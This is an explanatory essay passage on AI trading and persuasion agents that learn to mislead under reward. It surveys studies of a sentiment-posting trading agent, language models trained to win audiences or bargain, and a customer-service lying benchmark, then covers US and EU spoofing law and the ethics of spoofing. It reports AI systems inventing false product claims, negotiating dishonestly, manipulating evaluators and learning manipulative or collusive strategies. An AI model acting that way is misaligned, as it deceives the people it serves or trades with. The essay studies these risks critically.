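In his 2025 study of sentiment manipulation, Byrd returned to traders who can be misled. His agent traded in a simulated market that replayed real Nasdaq orders. About every 30 seconds, it chose how many shares to buy or sell, up to 2,000 at a time, and a sentiment from −1 to 1. It could hold or owe at most 1,000 shares. A program turned the sentiment into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and asked Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, to write a social media post as a stock analyst who felt that way. The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio since its last action.

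The agent's posts went into a feed written mostly by simulated analysts and traders. About once a minute, a second trader took a random sample of recent posts from the feed and used another language model to label each one positive, neutral or negative. It added up the labels, weighted by the model's confidence, and traded in the direction of the label with the highest total.

Byrd ran 180 trials without the agent's posts and 180 with them, covering eight stocks and one fund over five days. The posts raised the agent's average profit by about 50%, from $533 to $803 a day. Its profit rose for seven of the nine securities. For the chip company AMD, it rose from $437 to $1,200. For Google, it fell from $742 to $299, and for the software company Palantir, a $33 profit became a $15 loss.

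He concluded that the agent had learned to use its posts to move prices in its favour. Its only instruction was to maximise its reward, and it did not know what either number meant. This would extend the spoofing result in an important way, because the agent would have learned to mislead through language without being able to read or write.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. Profits varied a lot from trial to trial, often by more than $2,000 for a single stock. If all the trials were independent, the difference of $270 would have a standard error of about $197, so chance could plausibly have produced it. Both sets of trials used the same days, so comparing them day by day might give a clearer answer, but Byrd gives no significance test. Profits also changed a lot when there were no posts. The agent made $164 a day from Tesla when it was the only experimental trader in the market, and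 $826 when the second trader was present but could not see any posts from it. That increase is larger than the later rise to $1,344.

The losses of the trader who read the posts are also puzzling, because they grew only from an average of $17.30 a day to $19.75 while the agent gained $270. The agent might have used this trader's orders to move the price and then profited from the replayed Nasdaq orders, which could not react. The profit figures do not show whether that happened.

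Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of trading that the agent had trained on. In an earlier test without the second trader, the agent made $518 a day on that hour but only $20 in a later half hour. It may have learned when to post during that one hour rather than a method that would work on another day.

The comparison cannot show that the agent chose its sentiment deceptively, either. If the agent posted optimistically whenever it was buying, its posts would match its trades, and it could still profit when the other trader followed. Pumping and dumping would require optimistic posts while it was preparing to sell. Byrd does not report how often the agent's posts contradicted its trades. An agent that posted with a random tone would have been a useful control, because it would separate the effect of choosing the tone from the effect of posting at all.

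The language model added false statements of its own. For one post, the agent chose only the tone, and the language model wrote a complaint that somebody was pumping and dumping Apple shares, describing a sale of 10,000 shares that had not happened.

Byrd built the second trader to be open to manipulation because the experiment needed a target, so this trader could not learn to ignore the posts. He suggested replacing it with a trader that learns, to find out how much manipulation would make it stop using the feed. This would test the same threshold as in the earlier 40% example.

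There is also evidence that false text can mislead trading programs that nobody designed as victims. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on trading agents that use language models. In one study, attackers wrote fake financial news and refined it according to how an agent reacted. About 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, and 26.7% changed its trade. In another, altering headlines on a single day reduced annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points. Byrd's easily misled reader may therefore be fairly realistic, although the attackers in these studies set out to deceive and did not discover deception through reward.

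### Language models trained to win an audience

In Byrd's experiment, the language model itself never learned from profit. Ren and colleagues note that developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models directly on trading rewards, so it matters how this training affects a model's honesty. The closest evidence comes from outside finance.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, or social media posts from news articles. El and Zou prompted them to stay faithful to the source. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 characters who each read two messages and chose the one they preferred.

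El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the message that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to produce such messages more often. This is simpler than Q-learning, but like Q-learning it reinforces whatever succeeds. In the other method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on the messages.

They then asked GPT-4o to check 1,024 new messages from each model against their sources. In sales, it looked for claims that might count as unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. In elections and social media, it looked for what El and Zou call disinformation, which is any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. These are the results for text feedback.

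| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

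El and Zou mostly report relative increases, which make these changes look larger. Qwen's rate on social media rose by 188.6%, from about 17 messages in 1,024 to about 49. In sales, rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's rate by 57.1%, from about nine messages to about 15.

In their abstract, they also pair gains and harms from different training runs. They report a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, and the 14.0% comes from Llama after text feedback. The 4.9% gain in votes also comes from Llama, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation reported with it comes from Qwen, which gained only 2.4%. The gain and harm reported for social media come from the same run.

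Deception did not always increase with success. Llama won more social media contests while producing less disinformation. Qwen barely improved at sales but misrepresented products more often, so the audience's preferences do not fully explain the change in deception.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by facts such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18.0% across the two models and two training methods. Election disinformation did not change on average. Social media disinformation rose for Qwen after text feedback and fell in the other three cases.

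Their measures are fairly crude. In one post, the trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article had reported at least 78, which is an error. But the same test would also flag a correct number that wasn't in the article. In sales, a human checker and GPT-4o agreed on 18 of 20 messages, including all ten that the human considered acceptable. Ten messages are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1%, and when only 1 or 2% of messages are flagged, false alarms at that rate would make up a large share of them.

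Still, this training could favour invention. In one example, the untrained model did not mention what a watch case was made of. After training with text feedback, it praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone. The audience saw only the two pitches, so it could prefer the more specific one but could not check whether the detail was true. Only the instruction in the prompt favoured accuracy, and the training did not reward the model for following it.

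El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to people, who chose the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2% of the time. This is evidence that what the model learned from a simulated audience also appeals to real customers. It does not show that the false claims in the pitches appealed to people, or that anyone believed them.

### Bargaining for profit

A bargaining agent's reward is closer to a trader's, since the agent earns money directly from the deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had two language models play a buyer and a seller. Each had a private limit, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a price and a written message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Otherwise they continued, and if they never agreed, both earned nothing.

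Suppose the buyer would pay up to $2.00 for a bag of rice and the seller would accept $1.00. If the buyer offers $1.60 and the seller asks for $1.40, they trade at $1.50 and each gains 50 cents. Now suppose the seller falsely writes that it cannot go below $1.70, and the buyer believes this and offers $1.80. If the seller asks for $1.70, the price is $1.75 and the seller gains 75 cents. A reward for profit favours the false claim whenever it raises the seller's gain like this, even if the reward has no term for lying.

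Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to negotiate as the buyer, the seller or both, with its own profit as the reward. In several versions of the training, the model became better at negotiating but less honest than it was before training. GPT-5.2, another language model, rated honesty using the full conversation and both sides' true limits, on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being fully helpful even against one's own interest. Different judges gave different scores but ranked the experiments in nearly the same order.

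When the buyer and seller trained together, they bargained aggressively rather than settling on an even split of the gains. The seller usually did better, and the total gains were lower than before training. The total depends only on whether they reach a deal, so more negotiations must have failed.

Reward increased dishonesty that was already present. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested five models without this training, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When one side knew both sides' limits and the other knew only its own, the informed side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 on the honesty scale, close to "misleading but technically true". Its misleading statements did not get it a better price. In all five models, the uninformed side got more of the gains because it opened with more demanding offers. Misleading statements can therefore be common in a model before anyone rewards them,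 and may bring no benefit until training makes the model better at using them.

The other side in these negotiations was also a language model and was not built to be misled. It could discount what it read and make its own offers, and in joint training it learned too. The experiment is therefore better evidence than Byrd's or El and Zou's that an agent can learn to mislead a capable opponent. But the opponents were still programs, and the bargaining covered ten cheap products, such as rice and soap.

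### When a business reward did not increase lying

A language model may say something false by mistake, so a rise in errors can look like a rise in deception. *Moloch's Bargain* does not separate the two, but KnownLieBench, a test described in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), does. The model plays a customer service agent for a company that would rather not give a customer what it owes, such as a refund. Before the conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to. A later denial counts as a lie only if the model answered correctly.

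The test covers 64 cases in which the customer is owed something and 48 in which a refusal is correct. In one condition, the model is given a business objective that favours refusing but is not instructed to lie. In another, it is instructed to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation. A control condition has no conflicting incentive. Of the 18 models tested, some rarely lied when given only the business objective, while others lied in several kinds of case.

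The researchers then used the test to train models. Training that rewarded honesty reduced the rate of lying. None of the rewards that favoured the business caused a statistically significant increase in lying. Separately, training directly on successful deception did not make lies more frequent under the business objective, though it made them more successful in the control condition.

This result counts against the idea that any reward opposed to a customer's interests will produce more lying, but it does not rule out a small effect. A single run of the test includes at most 192 scored conversations under the business objective, so a rise of a few percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

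One possible explanation is that the simulated customer could look up its own record and the company's policy, and trusted the agent less in later conversations after catching a false claim. Lying was therefore a less reliable way to earn reward than inventing details was with El and Zou's audience. But the models also differed in how they were trained and how often they lied to begin with, so the customer's ability to check may not be the reason.

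The KnownLieBench paper cites two 2025 studies in which language models optimised for human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators and to manipulate vulnerable users. In those cases too, the model's reward came from the person it was misleading.

### Which conditions recur

These agents had different rewards and very different means of influence, but those that learned to manipulate or mislead did so under similar conditions. Each agent's reward depended on how something outside it responded, the agent could influence that response, and the reward included no penalty for misleading. These conditions applied to both the order book and the bargaining messages, even though a trader can cancel an order and a negotiator cannot take back what it has written.

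The studies differ more in who or what responded to the agent.

| What the agent did | Who or what responded | Could they check or adapt? | Change with training or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed in Byrd's 2022 market | Ten book-reading traders | No | Large profits from behaviour that looked like spoofing |
| Moved a benchmark | A contract formula | No | Greater gains from the benchmark |
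| Exploited its own price impact | A price formula | No | Small profits, but only at low and medium volatility |
| Set the tone of posts | One trader with a fixed rule | No | Higher average profit, possibly by chance |
| Wrote for an audience | A language model playing 20 characters | No, it saw only the messages | More deception on most measures, less on some |
| Bargained | Another language model | Yes, and in some runs it also learned | Higher profit and less honesty |
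| Served customers | A language model playing a customer | Yes, it could look up the policy | No clear increase in lying |

The results of Byrd's two experiments and El and Zou's depend on receivers that could not protect themselves. The book-reading traders and the trader who read the posts kept following the same rule however much they lost, and El and Zou's audience never saw the facts. We can therefore infer little from the size of these effects about people who can check a claim or stop listening. The manipulation in the benchmark and price-impact studies does not depend on misleading anybody, so these studies are evidence that a learner can find a profitable manipulation, but not that it will learn to deceive. The bargaining study is the only one of the seven in which agents clearly became more dishonest towards someone who could respond.

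El and Zou changed the audience's characters, and KnownLieBench varied how much customers initially trusted the agent, but neither compared agents trained against receivers who could check claims with agents trained against receivers who could not. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented claims because they can draw on outside knowledge. Their experiment could test this if half of the simulated customers saw the product description before choosing a pitch.

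## How the law treats spoofing without human intent

Traders who cannot tell a spoof order from a genuine one depend partly on the law to deter spoofers. In the United States, whether an order was a spoof depends on what somebody intended when placing it. This test is hard to apply if the order came from a policy that a program learned for itself. European Union law gives more weight to an order's effect on the market and also requires firms to test their trading programs.

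### The US definition

Congress banned spoofing in 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act added a provision to the Commodity Exchange Act. The provision defines spoofing as placing an order to buy or sell "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". It covers futures and other derivatives on trading venues registered with the CFTC, but not ordinary shares.

In its 2013 guidance, the CFTC interpreted the ban on spoofing as requiring intent "beyond recklessness". Accidental, negligent and even reckless conduct does not count as spoofing, and neither does cancelling an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade. But a single spoof is enough for a violation, even if somebody filled part of the order.

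Some commenters on the draft wanted the CFTC to require an intent to mislead other traders and exploit the deception. The CFTC declined to interpret the provision as requiring any manipulative intent. A prosecutor has to prove that the trader meant to cancel the order but doesn't have to prove an intent to move the price, which is what the causal test of intention looks for.

The same provision prohibits two other practices, and the CFTC applies a different mental standard to each of the three:

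- Buying above the lowest available offer, or selling below the highest available bid, is a violation whatever the trader intended.
- Disrupting orderly trading in the closing period, when the settlement price is determined, requires at least recklessness.
- Spoofing requires an intent to cancel.

Congress included recklessness in the closing-period rule but not in the spoofing definition, so a court is unlikely to treat the omission as an oversight. The closing-period rule could still cover some unintended spoofing, because the CFTC applies it to unfilled bids that send false signals. A firm might violate it by recklessly running an agent that spoofs just before settlement. Recklessness here means being so careless that the person almost certainly realised what they were doing.

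For shares such as ABC, prosecutors have to use more general laws. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) names the anti-fraud section of the Securities Exchange Act and the wire fraud statute as two they might apply to AI trading. Courts have accepted recklessness as enough under the main rule based on the anti-fraud section, at least where the danger of misleading others was known or obvious. The CFTC has had a similar rule against deceptive trading since 2011. A firm that ignored clear signs of trouble might therefore be liable for fraud even if it had not spoofed in the legal sense.

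### Inferring intent from a program

Traders rarely say that they plan to cancel an order, so courts infer the plan from other evidence. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, did this in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), where a computer placed the orders.

Coscia traded futures for about ten weeks in 2011 with two programs he had commissioned. In one copper trade, his program offered five contracts slightly above the market price and placed large bids at rising prices below that offer. After the five contracts sold, the program bid for five at a lower price, placed offers for 184, bought its five, and cancelled those offers. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. He repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

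The prosecution had to prove that the defendant intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. Much of its evidence was statistical.

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
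| Average order size as a share of average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

The programmer also testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy". He said the programs would cancel them after a short time, when somebody filled part of them, or when the small orders had filled. The court found that these settings clearly showed an intent to cancel.

Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing concrete distinguished him from them. The court answered that a lawful order may depend on later events. A trader who places a stop-loss order, for example, wants to sell if the price falls to a certain level, whereas Coscia never wanted to trade on his large orders.

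Most of this evidence would also be available against an agent that had taught itself to spoof. Four of the six pieces of evidence of intent that the court listed came from trading records, and an investigator could calculate the same fill rates and cancellation times for Byrd's agent. The other two came from the programmer, and there might be nobody who could give such testimony about a learned policy.

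An agent's table of Q-values could contain rules much like those in Coscia's programs, such as bidding while it holds shares and cancelling once it has sold them. But Coscia had asked for his programs' rules, so they revealed his intentions. The agent's rules emerge from training, and though they describe what it will do, its owner may never have looked at them.

The US provision also covers conduct "of the character of" spoofing. But the court treated the words about intent to cancel as the definition of spoofing, so a prosecutor would have difficulty using the looser phrase against a firm without that intent.

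### The European rules

Under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, placing an order is market manipulation if the order gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The definition does not mention an intent to cancel. A trader can defend an order by showing that they placed it for legitimate reasons and in line with a market practice the authorities accept. A 2024 amendment, parts of which took effect in June 2026, mainly changed what companies must disclose and when.

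This test suits a learning agent better, but it still requires asking what the trader wanted. A bid for 4,000 ABC shares is misleading only if nobody wants the shares, and the order book doesn't show whether anybody does. That may be partly why *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* still describes the EU's assessment of manipulation as based on scienter, the legal term for a guilty state of mind. Intent also matters for punishment, because a separate directive requires criminal penalties only for serious, intentional manipulation.

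EU firms also have obligations that apply before anyone is misled. Under the MiFID II trading rules, a firm must test its algorithms before deployment and after any material change, so that they do not contribute to disorderly markets or facilitate abusive practices.

In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator explained how national supervisors should apply these rules. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) is not binding, but several points bear directly on learning agents:

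- Retraining a machine learning component is one of the changes after which a firm should consider testing again.
- Small recalibrations can add up to a material change, and the firm has to manage this risk.
- A firm that uses somebody else's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules.
- Having a human approve each order does not take a program outside the rules if the program chose the price, quantity or timing.

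The second point matters for an agent that keeps learning after deployment. The learning rate of Byrd's agent never fell below 0.1, so each new profit or loss could still change its estimates noticeably. No single update would look like a new algorithm, but after a few weeks the agent's policy could differ from the one the firm tested.

Not all existing tests look for manipulation. The stress test, for example, checks whether a firm's systems can process twice their recent peak volume, so a spoofing agent could easily pass it. To detect spoofing, a firm has to examine sequences of orders, preferably in a simulated market where other traders can react to them.

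*Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, summarises the briefing's advice on AI. Compliance staff should understand how AI affects a trading algorithm's decisions, and firms should consider AI in their yearly self-assessments. When firms design the controls that block faulty orders, they should consider the risks of signals from reinforcement learning, which the briefing mentions by name. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team should monitor algorithms in real time. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it does not class trading as a high-risk use of AI, though the list of high-risk uses is reviewed each year.

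### One firm under both sets of rules

Suppose a firm trains an agent to trade futures, with profit as its only reward. The agent can place and cancel limit orders, and it learns to spoof. The firm deploys it without knowing this. A month later, an exchange notices that other traders have filled 40% of the agent's small orders but only 0.1% of its large ones.

In the United States, these figures would be good evidence that the agent's policy was to cancel its large orders, but much weaker evidence that anyone at the firm intended this. The firm intended to run the agent and let it cancel orders according to its policy, but every firm with a trading program intends the same. Byrd similarly writes that the CFTC's guidance may mean that inadvertent spoofing by a learning agent is not a violation.

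The firm would be harder to defend in the EU. The large bids could amount to manipulation if they misled other traders about demand, even though nobody at the firm planned it. The agent's pursuit of profit would be a weak defence, since most manipulators also seek profit.

If the firm had never tested the agent, this would probably make no difference to a spoofing charge in the US, because spoofing requires more than negligence. In the EU, the firm would have broken the testing rules whether or not its agent had misled anyone, and a supervisor would not need to decide what the large bids meant.

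The firm might instead have seen warning signs. Perhaps an engineer reported that the agent made nearly all its money when it had large bids open, and a manager replied that the results were too good to interrupt. This looks like recklessness, which would support a fraud case in the US but not a spoofing case. If the manager understood that the agent was going to cancel almost every large bid and let it keep trading, the firm's position would be much closer to Coscia's, because from then on it would be knowingly sending orders it expected to cancel. Courts can also treat people as knowing something they deliberately avoided finding out.

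These are the likely results, though any real case would depend on its evidence.

| What the firm did | US spoofing ban | US anti-fraud rules | EU manipulation ban | EU testing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested carefully and found nothing | Probably not violated | Probably not violated | Possibly violated | Probably met |
| Skipped testing, saw no warning signs | Probably not violated | Violated only if skipping the tests was reckless | Possibly violated | Violated |
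| Saw warning signs and continued | Not violated if the firm was only reckless | Possibly violated | Possibly violated | Possibly violated |
| Knew that the agent spoofed and continued | Probably violated | Probably violated | Probably violated | Probably violated |

A US firm that wants to avoid a spoofing charge is safer, up to a point, if it does not look closely at how its agent makes money, because every test that might reveal spoofing could also produce evidence that the firm knew about it.

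### When the agent wants its order filled

The US definition has another gap, because an agent can place an order to tilt the order book without any obvious intent to cancel it. The market maker that Cartea and colleagues modelled chose a large bid for this purpose, but sometimes preferred to have it filled. Coscia's defence was that other traders could trade against his orders, and it failed because his programs were built to avoid that. The same defence would be much stronger for an agent that preferred a fill.

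This preference can depend on how averse the agent is to holding inventory. One number in its reward could therefore determine whether its behaviour met the US definition, even though other traders would see the same sequence of orders either way.

A prosecutor could argue that an agent that wants one unit but bids for several hundred intends to cancel the rest. But oversized orders can be honest. Commenters told the CFTC that some traders enter them to make sure of meeting their hedging needs and then cancel what is left over. The CFTC did not exempt partially filled orders, so it would have to distinguish these traders from spoofers case by case.

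The EU test does not depend on cancellation, so it could cover the extra quantity if that quantity misled other traders about demand. The test would be harder to apply if the agent was willing to buy the full amount, because the bid would be accurate when the agent placed it.

### What regulators say about traders that learn

ESMA's briefing gives the most specific guidance, since it covers both retraining and reinforcement learning. It describes how firms should test and control such systems, but does not settle who is liable when a firm does so and its agent still manipulates the market.

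Dou et al. (2025) report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets, approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning and warned that trading algorithms could learn to collude without any agreement, communication or intention. Collusion is a different offence from spoofing, but it raises the same difficulty for laws that require intent. *The Agentic Regulator* describes the SEC, the CFTC and FINRA as planning and discussing how to oversee AI. The CFTC's guidance on spoofing dates from 2013 and does not discuss programs that learn.

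It is unclear whether any regulator has brought a case over an agent that learned to spoof on its own. In Coscia's case, the programs did what he had asked for. In April 2026, lawyers at Ropes & Gray discussed the difficulty of proving intent and cited academic studies in which AI agents had independently discovered manipulative and collusive strategies. A case of learned spoofing would also be hard to recognise from outside, because trading records alone do not show whether a person wrote the policy or an agent learned it.

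### Proposals for changing the law

*Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, 2021) examined what happens to these laws when trading agents become autonomous. In their summary of the article, Azzutti and Stiehl argued that liability based on intent and causation could stop working when an agent is a "black box", meaning that its developers cannot fully understand or predict it. Nobody planned the abusive trades, and it may be impossible to say which design decision led to them. They noted that most trading systems in 2021 still combined human and machine decisions, but thought that autonomous agents could appear soon and that the risks were more pressing than the public generally realised.

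In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, Rauterberg (2025) expects AI to push regulators away from punishing particular people for manipulation and towards rules set in advance that shape the whole market. Four changes to the law would move in this direction to different degrees.

**Attributing intent to the deployer.** The law could treat the agent's intentions as those of the firm that runs it. There is a precedent in US commodities law, which already makes a company answerable for what its employees do in their work. This approach would leave the definition of spoofing unchanged and apply it to programs as well as traders. The main objection is that an employee has a mind whose intentions the law can attribute to the company, while an agent that has only a table of expected rewards may have nothing comparable. A court could try the causal test instead, but it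 would need the firm's training system to rerun the agent's training without book-reading traders, and experts would argue about the simulation. It may also be unfair to convict people of an intentional crime when they had no idea it was happening.

A firm could be held strictly liable for its agent's misleading orders, whatever it knew or intended. Euronews (2025) reported a similar proposal to make those responsible for deploying AI answer for its effects on the market. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* proposes replacing the scienter-based assessment with a test that emphasises harm to the market. It also proposes giving ESMA more central power and using private "bounty-hunters" to help enforce the rules.

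Making firms liable for the full harm would strongly deter spoofing. In Byrd's market, the learner with bids of 1,500 shares made a profit equal to only 2.4% of the losses of the traders it misled. If the firm running it had to pay for those losses whenever a regulator caught it, spoofing would stop being profitable on average once the chance of being caught passed 2.4%. If the firm only had to give back its profit, spoofing would remain profitable unless the regulator caught it every time.

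But someone still has to decide which orders are misleading. Strict liability works for trades at worse than the best available price, because anyone can compare the two prices. There is no similar check for spoofing, because genuine large bids move prices too. Nearly a third of the large orders that Fabre and Challet studied could have worked as spoofs. A firm facing a multimillion-dollar claim might stop placing large visible orders, and other traders would lose the information that honest orders contain.

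Under a negligence standard, a firm would be liable for its agent's spoofing only if it had not taken reasonable care. The EU's testing duties suggest what reasonable care might involve, and a careful firm would not be punished for something it could not have found. In the US, Congress would probably have to change the statute, since the current definition of spoofing requires intent.

It is hard to prove that better testing would have made a difference. If a firm skips its tests and its agent learns to spoof only after two weeks of live trading, the firm can argue that a test before deployment would have found nothing. A firm might also test each agent separately and miss a spoof divided between two of them, as Warlick warned. If a firm was careful, the traders its agent misled would have to bear their own losses.

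The law could offer a safe harbour to firms that test and monitor their agents to an agreed standard. The codified best practices that Byrd has called for to avoid inadvertent spoofing could provide that standard. *The Agentic Regulator* proposes four layers of oversight that would make the monitoring more demanding. A module beside each trading model would check the model's behaviour within milliseconds, and the firm would combine the results from all its models. Regulators would run their own programs on anonymised data from many firms, which could reveal patterns that no single firm can see. Independent auditors would check the system.

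A safe harbour would also change the incentive to stay ignorant. If a firm found its agent spoofing, stopped it and reported the conduct, the firm would be better off than one that had never looked.

Firms might aim to pass the test instead of preventing the harm. A developer could retrain an agent until the approved spoofing detector no longer flagged it, then deploy it with legal protection even if the agent had only learned a kind of spoofing that the detector missed. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by limiting the protection to penalties, so that firms would still have to return any profit from spoofing. They could also withdraw the protection from a firm that retrained its agent without testing it again.

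## Whether learned spoofing is wrong, and who is responsible

A ban on spoofing does not prove that spoofing is wrong, and some traders and philosophers think it should be legal. If they are right, an agent that learns to spoof has only learned to trade well. Even if spoofing is wrong, there may be nobody to blame, because everyone who built and ran the agent may have acted in good faith.

### What an order tells other traders

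The simplest objection to spoofing is that it is deceptive. Other traders take a bid for 4,000 ABC shares as a sign that somebody wants to buy them, but the spoofer does not want any.

Cooper, Davis and Van Vliet (2016), in *The Mysterious Ethics of High-Frequency Trading*, argue that a limit order is an instruction, so it cannot be true or false. Any limit order, including a spoof, commits the sender to trade if somebody accepts it. Traders who infer more than this are guessing at the sender's plans, and they can guess wrong even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Suppose a program posts an order to exploit a price difference between two exchanges, then cancels it when the difference disappears. A second program may already have sent an order to accept the offer, on the false assumption that it was still open.

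Krawczyk (2025), in *Why Spoofing Should Not Be Deregulated and Permitted in Financial Markets*, replies that people can deceive with real orders, just as they can with true statements. A spoofer chooses the size, side and timing of its order to make the false conclusion as likely as possible. The program in the example above would have been just as well off if nobody had noticed its order. A bid is both a commitment to trade and evidence that somebody wants to, and the spoofer honours the commitment but profits from the false evidence.

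This shows that spoofing is deceptive, but not that it is wrong. Krawczyk quotes Kant's remark that people can deceive without making any statement. Kant's example was packing your luggage so that people think you are leaving on a journey. He did not count this as a lie because nobody had a right to know your plans. Traders have no general duty to reveal their plans either. An investor who wants 4,000 ABC shares may show a bid for only 200 at a time, which is called iceberging. Cooper and colleagues point out that this also misleads other traders about demand, but that nobody considers it misconduct.

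Hersch, in *You Can Bluff but You Should Not Spoof*, argues that iceberging protects information that belongs to the trader, while spoofing distorts public information about supply and demand. But both practices hide the trader's intentions and change what the public sees. A better distinction is that the investor wants every share in the visible part of an iceberg order. Someone who takes the order book at face value will underestimate total demand but will not be wrong about any order in it. A spoof, however, shows demand that does not exist. In the robot experiment, the equivalent of spoofing would be flashing a light beside the poison, rather than staying dark beside the food.

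### The comparison with bluffing

Albert Carr argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968 that business has the ethics of a game. Lee (2006), in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, quotes him comparing most business bluffing to a bluff in poker, which "does not reflect on the morality of the bluffer". A university teaching outline, *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, separates Carr's factual claims from his moral ones. Carr thought that businesspeople commonly break ordinary moral rules, that most of them accept this, and that they must do so to succeed. These factual claims could all be true without making the conduct right.

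Cooper and colleagues make a more careful version of the argument. They consider a game fair if everyone who knew its rules would choose to play. Poker players accept that others may bluff, but nobody would knowingly play against an opponent who could read the backs of the cards. They argue that spoofing is like bluffing because other traders can "call" it by trading against the order. In the ABC example, anyone with 4,000 shares to sell could have made the spoofer pay $39,960 for shares it did not want.

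In practice, other traders rarely get the chance to accept a spoofer's order. They filled very few of Michael Coscia's large orders, and the spoofer in Byrd's simulated market could reach the exchange far faster than the traders it misled. A poker player who could take back a bet whenever an opponent reached for their chips would not be bluffing in the usual sense. Spoofing still carries risk, since Byrd's learning agent apparently suffered its worst losses when others filled its bids. But how closely spoofing resembles bluffing depends on how easily others can accept the order, and a spoofer's speed can make that nearly impossible. Cooper and colleagues themselves note that spoofing was impractical in the old trading pits, because a trader had to stand by an offer or be driven from the exchange.

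They also argue that traders consent to deception by entering a market whose rules allow it. Hersch compares these traders to someone who moves to a high-crime neighbourhood because they cannot afford anywhere else near their job. That person knows about the crime but has not consented to it, and may well ask the police to do more.

More basically, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, the argument from consent covers only deception that the official rules allow. Where the rules prohibit spoofing, traders have, if anything, agreed to a market without it. Hersch notes that Carr, too, defended bluffing only within the law. The comparison with poker may therefore be a reason to change the rules, but it does not excuse spoofing while it is banned. A learned spoof might escape the US ban because nobody intended it, but that gap in the definition does not mean other traders have agreed to be misled.

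### Who loses

The best-known defence of spoofing from a trader is about who it hurts. John Arnold, one of the largest traders of commodity futures until he retired in 2012, made this argument in a 2015 Bloomberg column, which softdown (2015) reposted on a trading forum in *Article on "flipper" and "spoofing" strategies from John Arnold*.

Arnold complained about fast programs that detect a large order and trade ahead of it, so that whoever placed the order gets a worse price. He called this front-running, a term that usually refers to brokers who trade ahead of their own clients. He had spent millions of dollars on software to disguise his firm's orders, which most traders could not afford. A spoof makes these programs trade ahead of an order that is about to be cancelled, and they lose money. In Arnold's view, the deception affects no one else. He argued that if both practices were legal,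 neither would be widespread, because spoofing makes front-running risky and is profitable only while front-running exists.

Byrd's simulation only appears to support him. The book-reading traders lost money to the learned spoofer, while the value and zero-intelligence traders gained on average. These gains and losses cancel out, so the total cannot show whether the spoofing was harmful. That depends on whether losses caused by deception matter more than windfalls to bystanders, and most people would think they do, even if bystanders receive most of the money.

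The details also fit Arnold's account poorly. Most of the book-reading traders were losing money before anyone spoofed, so they were hardly successful predators. The fastest of them, which most resembled Arnold's front-runners, lost much less than the others and even profited from small spoof orders.

The bystanders' gains may be a product of the simulation too. Byrd's bystanders had their own estimates of what the stock was worth, but real investors often rely on the current price. In an example from Krawczyk, an investor wants to buy shares in company A because its dividends are 5% of its share price, compared with 4.85% at company B. When the market opens, a spoofer pushes A's price up by 5%. A's yield falls to about 4.76%, so she buys B instead. By the end of the day, A's price is back where it started. If she invested $10,000, the spoof has cost her $15 a year in dividends.

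The loss is small, and a spoof would rarely move a price that far for that long. Somebody who sold A that morning gained from it. But the investor never looked at the order book and lost money anyway, which Arnold thought could not happen. Krawczyk also cites a 2022 simulation by Hao Li and Steve Yang in which spoofing harmed investors who trade on fundamentals, at least while it was going on. Byrd's value traders benefited instead, so the benefit to bystanders does not seem to be a general result.

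### Does it matter that the victims are fast traders?

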